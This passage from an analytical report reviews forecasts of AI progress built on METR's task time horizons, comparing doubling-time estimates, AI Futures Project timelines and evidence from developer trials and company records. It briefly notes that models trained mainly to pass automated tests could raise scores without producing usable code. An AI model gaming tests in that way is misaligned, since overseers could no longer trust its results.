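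To test how firm that date was, they randomly altered their data 10,000 times for each source of error and recalculated the date. The sources included the choice of tasks and models, noise in the human times and the settings of the curve fit. The middle 80% of the dates covered about two years. The paper's introduction gives the range as mid-2028 to mid-2031, while its discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. When the researchers used only the growth from 2024 and 2025, half of the probability fell in late 2026 and 2027. They had little confidence in this version because it relied on only seven frontier models.

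The forecast holds only if the trend continues and the gains on METR's tasks carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to these two conditions, but altering the data at random tests neither. The interval of two or three years therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

METR ran a limited test of the second condition. Real work is messier than a test task, so METR scored its longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as scarce resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. If real work behaves the same way, its messiness delays the date by a fixed amount without changing the doubling time. But even METR's messier tasks are scored automatically, which real tasks rarely are, so the test covers only part of the difference between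 test tasks and real work.

### From a horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. It defines this as an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A one-month horizon is a result on METR's tests, so the project's members need to connect it to whether a company would make that choice.

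The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes the connection through "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In outline, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would have, usually at 80% success.
2. The forecaster assumes how horizons grow as effective compute grows. Each doubling of the horizon may need the same multiple of effective compute as the one before, or a smaller one, in which case growth is superexponential.
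3. These two choices fix the amount of effective compute at which an automated coder arrives.
4. A simulation works out when AI companies will reach that amount. It allows for AI systems that speed up research before they can take it over.

Forecasters run the simulation many times with different inputs to get a range of dates. The simulation's doubling time can vary, unlike the simple formula's, so the date changes if companies get less compute or if AI makes research faster.

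Changes to the model's structure have also moved the date a great deal. The median date for full automation of coding is three to five years later in the project's December 2025 model than in the model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The project attributes more of this shift to better modelling, mainly of how AI speeds up AI research, than to new observations.

Forecasters have chosen very different thresholds for the first step. Moss compared growth curves using a threshold of 125 years, which he took from the project's work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, used three years for his forecast and then lowered it to one. Because 125 years is longer than any programmer's career, a threshold that high makes sense only as an allowance for everything that METR's tasks leave out.

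In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one, and his median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change. The update also revised the doubling times.

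If growth accelerates, the cut explains even less, because it removes the last doublings, which are the shortest. The next table shows this with a simplified calculation that starts from an 80% horizon of 4 hours. That is the figure for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 on the version of METR's chart that the technology writer Naam uses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The first doubling takes four months in both columns.

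| Threshold at 80% success | Doublings | Wait if every doubling takes 4 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work year | 9.0 | 36 months | 24 months |
| 3 work years | 10.6 | 42 months | 27 months |
| 125 work years | 15.9 | 64 months | 33 months |

Raising the threshold from a one-year time horizon to a 125-year one delays the forecast date by more than two years if growth is steady, but by eight months if growth accelerates mildly. The exact threshold therefore matters less to a forecaster who expects acceleration, but that forecaster has to justify the assumed rate of acceleration, and METR's data aren't enough to determine it.

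### Allowing for the gap between tests and real work

If systems manage tasks only one third as long in real work as on METR's suite, a forecaster can triple the threshold to compensate. Redwood Research's factor of two or three for companies' internal tasks delays the forecast date by four to six months if horizons double every four months. Naam compares 80% horizons estimated for METR-style tasks with records of actual use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times longer. Adjusting for that gap would add about 20 months at the same doubling time.

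Redwood Research sees no sign that the gap is growing quickly, while Naam argues that it widens every month. For distant dates, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If it is growing, horizons in real work double more slowly than METR's, and a single correction to the threshold is not enough. For example, if METR-style horizons double every four months and the gap doubles every year, horizons in real work double every six months.

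### Forecasts that no longer depend on horizons

By August 2026 the project's members had become doubtful about using horizons as the anchor. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different dates.

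They added two other anchors, the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at those companies work with AI than without it. Their simplest uplift forecast uses the date formula again. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the quantity (uplift − 1) grows exponentially:

date = start + doubling time × log₂((uplift at threshold − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

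Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Reaching an uplift of 20 requires log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings. These take 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The threshold is easier to defend here, because uplift is close to what an automated coder is meant to provide, but today's level is much less certain and now accounts for most of the uncertainty. Kokotajlo treats METR's measured uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and 1.04 pushes it back to April 2030.

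The three anchors gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the anchors share a model and the same people chose the inputs. Each anchor sets only the effective compute that an automated coder needs, and the shared model then calculates when companies will reach it.

Each author weighted the anchors to produce an overall forecast, on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. These were their dates for an automated coder:

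| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are more than two years apart, although the authors use the same model and discuss the same evidence. Lifland's range alone covers 43 years. Personal judgment played a similar role in the original scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland explained that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

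### The November 2026 update

Three months later, the same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave much earlier dates, even though its milestone is more demanding. The milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

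Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The main cause was METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise be, and they extended the new pace in several ways:

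| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
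| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods don't use a time horizon. The group best known for turning METR's chart into dates had found evidence it considered more direct.

The last date, February 2027, is the earliest and deserves the most caution. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026 had less than a 4% chance, so keeping only the simulations that match that speed-up leaves a small and unusual group. In the middle simulation of that group, AI's research taste already equals that of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's tests from the same month as the update, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Those tests covered public models, and Anthropic's internal ones may have been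 better, but the results are still a reason to doubt these simulations. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

All of these dates also depend on METR's estimate of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index behind the estimate could exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't test the estimate because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Zvi accepts that progress is accelerating but worries that some forecasters are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

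### Horizons calculated from a capability index

Where METR has no reliable horizon for a model, some forecasters estimate one from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Naam gives the usual rule of thumb. Among the models METR has measured, a rise of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. For a model with a score of E, the estimate is

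horizon = h₀ × 2^((E − E₀) ÷ 5)

where h₀ and E₀ are the horizon and score of a model that METR has measured. If a model with a 4-hour horizon is followed by one that scores ten points higher, the new model's estimated horizon is 16 hours.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models could do 30- to 40-hour tasks. His estimate is close to the work week that news reports gave for METR's November results. This agreement gives some support to using an index over short distances, but it is only one comparison.

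The method becomes circular when a forecaster uses it to show that horizons are still growing exponentially. The calculated horizons contain no information beyond the index, so they can't confirm it. An index that rises by a steady 15 points a year always converts to a horizon that doubles every four months, even if no model has attempted a month-long task. If the index begins to rise 1.9 times as fast, the calculated doubling time falls to about two months.

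The conversion may also fail on longer tasks, because the five-point rule comes from models whose horizons METR could measure. If tasks of several weeks turn out to be unusually hard, a model could keep gaining points on short benchmark questions while its real horizon stayed the same. A forecaster could detect this only by testing the model on long tasks, and forecasters use the conversion because those tasks are scarce. Even a small error in the rule adds up. If a doubling really takes six points instead of five, a 30-point rise means five doublings instead of six, and the estimated horizon is twice as long as it should be.

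### Why a month or a year should matter

None of these calculations shows that AI becomes able to do something important at a particular horizon. METR's case for a one-month horizon relies partly on how long new employees take to become useful. The source that Kwa and colleagues cite for this gives a range from a few weeks to more than a year. The longest time is more than ten times the shortest, so at a four-month doubling time, the onboarding argument can't fix the date to within a year.

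More modestly, Kwa and colleagues also say they can't rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even at 50% reliability, would transform society or be able to cause catastrophic harm. That possibility is a good reason for governments and companies to prepare before AI reaches a one-month horizon, but a much weaker reason to predict that the transformation will happen then.

People who set the threshold at a year argue that a system able to finish a year-long project in software or machine learning research could do most of what AI researchers do. Others usually reply that researchers also manage people and choose which projects are worth a year. METR's tasks leave out that choice, because the person who writes a task has already decided what to do and how to tell whether it worked. This omission matters more for longer projects, because a poor choice of research direction can waste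 a whole year rather than an hour.

METR's tasks also leave out working with others. Few people spend a year alone on one job with a fixed goal that a program can check, so METR would have trouble finding enough tasks to measure a one-year horizon directly. Real projects of that length involve colleagues, shared equipment and changing plans, and Kwa and colleagues list such features among the differences between their tasks and realistic ones. A one-year threshold on METR's scale therefore describes work that hardly exists. The threshold may still be useful if ability on such tasks rises together with ability on real projects, but that needs separate evidence.

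An automated coder also needs permission to act. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder by whether a company would prefer its AI to its engineers if it had to choose between them. A company that preferred the AI could still require people to approve every change, for fear of errors or of what the system might do with its access.

The threshold can also be too high. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research when the best public systems had horizons of about a work week. Infobae reports that the company's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. An assistant that does many tasks of a few hours each can save a researcher a lot of time without completing a month-long project. A forecaster who expected AI to accelerate AI research only once horizons reached one month would have predicted too late a date. A horizon threshold suits capabilities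 that require long unsupervised work better than those that people and AI can achieve together.

### Public release dates as the time axis

A company that built an automated coder would use it internally before releasing it. METR's trend is based on release dates, so a forecaster who uses it to predict when an automated coder will arrive has to subtract the time between the end of training and release.

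A model can remain unreleased for months after training. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. The oldest had been ready for at least three months, which is most of a doubling at the recent rate. METR also identified an Anthropic model from 2022 that was never released. In its account of its model Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported that the index had been rising 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure was 1.9 because it included the newer unreleased models.

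A constant delay between training and release doesn't change the measured doubling time, but a growing delay makes progress look slower. Suppose the time horizons of a company's internal models double every four months for two years, while the release delay grows from nothing to six months. The horizons double six times in 24 months, but the public sees those doublings over 30 months, so the doubling time calculated from release dates is five months.

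Calls for restraint in 2026 made longer delays more likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leading companies to slow development, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. A company can respond by pausing training, or by continuing to train and holding back the resulting models. Both look like a flat stretch on METR's chart. The forecaster should make the predicted date later by the length of any pause in training. Pausing releases alone doesn't change when the company has the capability internally, but its next public model may appear on the chart as a sudden jump.

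## Earlier time-horizon forecasts compared with what happened

METR estimated in March 2025 that time horizons were doubling every seven months, and there are now twenty months of later results to check that against. Horizons grew faster than this, and by February 2026 the longest one measured was nearly four times what the trend implied. Forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do need to be graded separately, because someone can predict the horizon correctly and still be wrong about what a system with that horizon can do.

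### The March 2025 trend after eleven months

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. With METR's original doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for that date is

60 minutes × 2^(346 ÷ 207) = 191 minutes, or about 3.2 hours

METR measured about 12 hours. The old trend would have reached 12 hours only in March 2027, so Opus 4.6 was 13 months early.

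The same calculation for three earlier systems shows when the gap opened. All the measured values are from TH1.1.

| System | Released | Forecast at 207 days per doubling | Measured | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | 3.8 |

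The forecast was already too low by half in the summer of 2025. The jump from 2.1 to 3.8 rests on Opus 4.6 alone, whose horizon is the least certain in the table. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon of 5.3 hours would put Opus 4.6 five months ahead of the old trend, and 66 hours would put it two and a half years ahead. Barry's corrected estimate of about 7.6 hours would put it more than eight months ahead.

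METR's stated uncertainty about the growth rate doesn't explain the miss either. Even the fastest doubling time in its original interval, 166 days, gives a forecast of only 4.2 hours. The old trend fits the result only if the starting estimate was too low. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon had been 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the 207-day doubling time would have given a forecast of 5.6 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

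The check also mixes two task suites, since the doubling time comes from TH1 and the horizons come from TH1.1, which did not exist when METR made the forecast. METR calculated TH1 horizons only for models released up to November 2025, so Opus 4.6 has none. Switching to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. If it raised Opus 4.6's by a similar amount, its TH1 horizon would be between 8 and 11 hours, still more than twice the forecast.

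### Rates chosen after the fact

A doubling time of 97 days would have predicted Opus 4.6's result exactly, but only because it was calculated from that result, by dividing the 346 days by the 3.6 doublings that took place. Some growth rate will connect any two results. The shape of a curve can also match past results well and still give a poor forecast. In March 2025, METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date. The exponential fitted the past data much better, but within a year its forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four.

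A fairer test uses only rates published before the result came in. Kwa and colleagues had published a second rate, a doubling time of 118 days for 2024 onwards, which Cotra quotes in her post. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, it gives 7.6 hours for February 2026 and reaches 12 hours in late April, eleven weeks after Opus 4.6. That is a good forecast, but the METR researchers had sensible grounds for preferring six years of data to one. Someone who now says they should have used the faster rate is choosing between the two forecasts after seeing the result.

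METR published an even shorter doubling time, 89 days, on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 came out. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours, an 89-day doubling time gives a forecast of 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with 7.8 hours for the 131-day doubling time and 6.8 hours for the old 207-day one. All three forecasts fall within the interval measured for Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from this result which doubling time is most accurate. Even very different growth rates give similar forecasts over the ten weeks between the two releases.

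### A trend fitted only to earlier models

Holding back part of the data also avoids testing a trend on the results that produced it. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) did this in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will start to build software with AI instead of buying it. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizons of frontier models released in 2023 and 2024. They then extended the line past February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code, and compared it with the horizons of the frontier models that followed.

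All eight later models had longer horizons than predicted, and the median model's was 3.6 times as long as predicted. At seven months per doubling, that is about 13 months of progress, the same as in the worked check above.

The eight misses out of eight are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may all reflect a single surprise. If growth sped up once, around the turn of 2025, every later model would be above the old line. Malo and colleagues also made the split in October 2026, already knowing that progress had been fast since coding agents arrived, and they used the horizons that METR had recalculated for TH1.1. Nobody could have drawn their line at the end of 2024, because METR had not yet introduced the measure.

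The researchers list three limits of their study. It covers only selected frontier models, and a change in the mix of tasks may have contributed to the gap. They also resampled models but not tasks, so their intervals omit the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. In addition, they followed METR's rule of excluding horizons above 16 hours from the fit, which removed the longest horizon in the data, 17.4 hours for a model released in April 2026. The rule is reasonable, but it tends to make recent growth look slower because it can remove only high values.

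Their projections are a better test because they were published before the outcome. On the trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days, AI would reach a work-week horizon around December 2026. On the slower trend since 2019, it would do so in November 2027. According to news reports of METR's update, the best public models had reached about that level by 20 November 2026. The faster trend, using data that ended in April, was therefore nearly right, while the slower one was about a year late. The comparison is imperfect because METR's update used much longer tasks than the suite behind the projection. The next test is a work-month horizon, which the faster trend reaches in September 2027 (with an interval of April 2027 to February 2028) and the slower trend in November 2028.

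### Cotra's forecast and its retraction

On 14 January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR found that its time horizon was already halfway to her median.

Cotra withdrew the forecast soon afterwards. The results on individual tasks impressed her more than the 12-hour estimate. METR had rated 19 software tasks in its suite at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four every time. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

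She also went back over the arithmetic. Starting from five hours in January, the rates available to her would have given these horizons for the end of 2026:

| Period used for the rate | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She concluded that she would have done better to extend the previous year's growth instead of the previous seven years'.

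If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from the 40 hours reported in November, they will be a little over 50 hours at the end of December. Cotra's first forecast would then be too low by a factor of two, and her revised one too high by about the same factor. The two faster rates in the table come closest. Cotra's retraction probably went too far, understandably, because it responded to one very noisy result. The comparison is rough, though, because the reported 40 hours is a round number from a different suite.

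Her January predictions also covered a capability, the full automation of AI research and development. She gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and defined it as a company being able to fire its entire technical staff with progress slowing by only 25%. Other forecasters told her that 10% was high. After Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again, because she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out full automation. Nothing public by late November suggested that it had happened. That doesn't count against her, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen, and one outcome can't show whether 10% was the right number.

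Other capabilities arrived earlier than time horizons implied. Cotra mentions AI agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run), and others that had ported a very large game, all projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than a reader of METR's chart would have expected from systems with horizons of hours. These projects had unusually exact specifications. A forecaster who expected AI to complete month-long software projects only when it reached a one-month horizon would have been too late for projects like these, and might still be too early for ordinary ones.

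### The pace of AI 2027

Most of the trend-based forecasts above were too low. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, assumed that growth would accelerate, and its near-term numbers were too high. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, then 75% in a later assessment. At 65%, a development predicted for one year after publication would take about 18 months to arrive, and at 75% it would take 16.

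In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Another commenter noted that the accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* scenario predicted 4 hours by the end of the year. The commenter couldn't see how any company would release a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon by then, and took this as strong evidence against accelerating growth.

The commenter was right about the date. At the end of 2025, METR's figure for the leading system was 42 minutes, and the scenario had assumed 4 hours, nearly six times as long. But Malo and colleagues list an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the leading model of April 2026, and Naam's version of METR's chart shows 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The scenario had allowed nine months to reach 4 hours, and AI systems took about twelve to get near it, or roughly three-quarters of the forecast pace. Growth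 was so fast that a timing error of only a few months produced such a large gap in December.

Another participant in the thread checked the scenario against SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from about 64% at publication to 85% by the end of August 2025. It rose to 75%, about half the predicted gain. How fast progress appears relative to the scenario therefore depends on which measure is used.

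By November 2026, the project's members thought AI was speeding up AI research more than their scenario had predicted for that date. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland and Kokotajlo as saying that, if METR's study of Anthropic is right, the speed-up has already reached a level that the scenario reaches only five months later. If so, the scenario, which was too fast on benchmarks, was too slow on the effect its writers cared about most. That should worry anyone who uses time horizons to predict when AI research will be automated, because *AI 2027* expected the speed-up to come with longer horizons than the public models had.

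METR's estimate of the acceleration is highly uncertain, and at the low end of its range, the scenario might still be ahead. But the estimate was also higher than other informed people had expected. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. They all had access to METR's time horizons, which evidently did little to help them predict the acceleration.

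### Cybersecurity and quick reasoning

The UK's AI Security Institute keeps a separate series of time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer systems exceeded that trend too. Horizons grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second, so a forecast based on the first estimate would have been too low by about half after a year.

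This closely resembles METR's experience but doesn't independently confirm it. The institute tests models from many of the same companies, and METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks, so one improvement in training could raise both series.

The institute also has a simulated attack on a computer network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. An AI system first completed it in April 2026. Extending the cybersecurity series to 20 hours would forecast when the 50% horizon reaches that length. A first success could come earlier, because a system that usually fails will eventually succeed if it gets enough attempts.

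How much that matters depends on whether repeated attempts are independent. Suppose testers run a system ten times on a 20-hour task, and its chance of success follows METR's curve with a steepness of 1. If the runs are independent, the system needs only a 6.7% chance per run to have an even chance of at least one success, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 1.4 hours. If all ten runs always turn out the same way, repeating them doesn't help, and the system needs a 50% horizon of 20 hours. These horizons are 3.8 doublings apart, which is 18 months at the institute's faster rate and 30 months at its slower one. A forecaster using the series could have expected the first completion at some point in a period of a year and a half or more, but could not have picked out April 2026.

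METR's general series does somewhat better as a stand-in, perhaps by luck. Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 had assumed that AI would complete the exercise once METR's best 50% horizon reached 20 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach that length in mid-May 2026 if it doubled every 89 days, in early August at 131 days and in late December at 207 days. These dates are between one and eight months too late. Even the closest one relies on the untested assumption that this particular exercise is about as hard for AI as the average software task of the same length.

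The forecast that has failed fastest so far was for a different kind of horizon, measured on tasks that a model does without first writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). Using data from 2019 to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median prediction that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on the same tasks and put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Even 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028, and the middle of the range is close to the estimate for the end of the decade. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but it is consistent with the UK institute's figure of 30 minutes, which was measured on mathematics alone.

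### One year ahead and five years ahead

This record supports a rough range for a forecast one year ahead. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 in a year if it doubles every 207 days, and by a factor of 13.6 if it doubles every 97 days, as it did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, it would reach between about 135 and 545 hours by November 2027. AI will therefore probably reach METR's one-month threshold of 167 hours within the year, though the slow end of the range falls just short. Forecasters have been wrong by about this much in both directions, usually too low when they assumed a steady rate and too high when they assumed rapid acceleration.

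The fast and slow rates differ by a factor of 4 after one year and about 1,000 after five, so the range can't simply be extended to five years. Starting from 40 hours, the slow rate gives a time horizon of nine working years in late 2031, and the fast rate gives more than nine thousand. A one-year forecast that was off by a factor of four gives no reason to prefer either rate.

No five-year forecast of METR's horizon can be checked before March 2030. METR's trend goes back to 2019, but METR fitted it afterwards to results it already had. The longest real test is of Ngo's 2023 guess that the length of task AI could handle would grow tenfold every year and a half. Starting from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, his rate gives about 17 hours for November 2026, compared with the 40 hours reported. That is too low by a factor of 2.4 after more than three and a half years, which is impressive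 for a guess and closer than the 5 hours or so that METR's 207-day doubling time gives. But Ngo was describing a much more general ability than METR measures, and with so many guesses made in 2023, some were bound to be close.

The one-year results also come from a single period, in which a few companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. A five-year forecast could be affected by later changes, such as a limit on computing power, a further speed-up from AI research, or a deliberate pause. The twenty months of results include no example of a forecast that stayed accurate through such a change. METR's original trend did not hold when growth became faster in 2024.

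Cotra also thinks the measure itself may stop working before then. Unlike METR's tasks, a project of several months nearly always splits into smaller pieces. If AI can split projects this way, a system that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying out the parts. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply without much change in its underlying ability. Her METR colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested rating long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. So far this would have given nearly the same ratings as the current measure, because METR's tasks ran only to about 20 hours. Cotra doubts that dividing the work will succeed completely, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But if it succeeds even partly, a correct five-year forecast of the horizon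 would be little help in predicting when AI could do the projects.

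## Evidence from real work: trials and company records

Anyone who uses METR's trend to predict when AI will take over research or programming jobs assumes that horizons on test tasks carry over to ordinary work. A constant gap between the two would only make the predicted date later, but a growing gap would make forecasts less accurate the further ahead they extend.

### METR's checks on messier work

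In METR's early checks, models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones but improved about as fast on both, which suggested a constant gap. The comparison on METR's internal code changes gives an estimate of the gap's size. If contractors take 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers, a one-hour horizon on METR's scale covers only 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the code. But METR made this comparison only once and on a few tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

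Both checks also leave out what automatic scoring misses. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench's automated tests. Tests can confirm that a program gives the right output, but maintainers also have to consider whether other people can read the code and whether it will cause trouble later.

Rejecting half of the passing changes shortens the horizon by much more than half. A model that passes the tests on 80% of problems of a given length would produce acceptable code on only 40% of them, which is below the 50% needed to count toward the horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every length, no model could have a 50% horizon, since even a perfect test score would give only 50% acceptance. Maintainers presumably reject a smaller share of small changes than of large ones, so the true effect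 depends on how the rejection rate varies with length.

The finding also makes AI look somewhat worse than it would be in practice, because maintainers turn down some human contributions too, and a contributor can usually revise a rejected change after reading the comments. Forecasters need to know whether the rejected share is falling, which is still unknown. If companies train models mainly to pass tests, test scores could rise faster than the amount of usable code.

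### Developers timed with and without AI

METR has also measured whether AI saves people time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025; abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

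The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics specialists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's chart at the time, which corresponds to 3 to 12 minutes for an experienced maintainer. That makes the slowdown much less surprising, even though it seemed to contradict the chart. The trial also timed a person and a model working together. Explaining the task, waiting for the answer and checking it can take longer than writing the code when the developer already knows what to write.

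The models in that trial are now several generations old, and the result no longer holds. METR began a follow-up, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models probably do speed developers up by a meaningful amount, but that the study's design had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help a great deal and didn't want to risk having to work without it. That left the tasks where AI helped least, so the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw data.

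Other developers were running several agents at once. If a developer started three jobs together and all finished after two hours, the record would show two hours for each, although she had finished one every 40 minutes on average. METR is now exploring other methods, such as using software to analyse transcripts of coding sessions.

We would expect a change from a slowdown to a speed-up if horizons in real work were growing. We can't tell how fast they are growing, because the follow-up has no reliable effect size to compare with the earlier 19% slowdown.

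### OpenAI's records of its own research

Company records avoid the recruitment problem because they cover work that people were doing anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports success rates for tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents since January. An AI classifier read the sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. Success rates rose for tasks of several lengths, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

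OpenAI published a second post under the title *Research acceleration* on 18 November, this time giving the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own. The first two columns of figures below are OpenAI's. The other two come from drawing METR's curve through each pair of rates, with task lengths set at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4-hour tasks | Success on 4–8-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
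|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR has found doubling times of 131 days and 3.6 months for recent years. At those rates, METR's 50% horizon would have grown by a factor of 3.1 to 3.9 over the same period. The gap between the two horizons may therefore be widening slowly.

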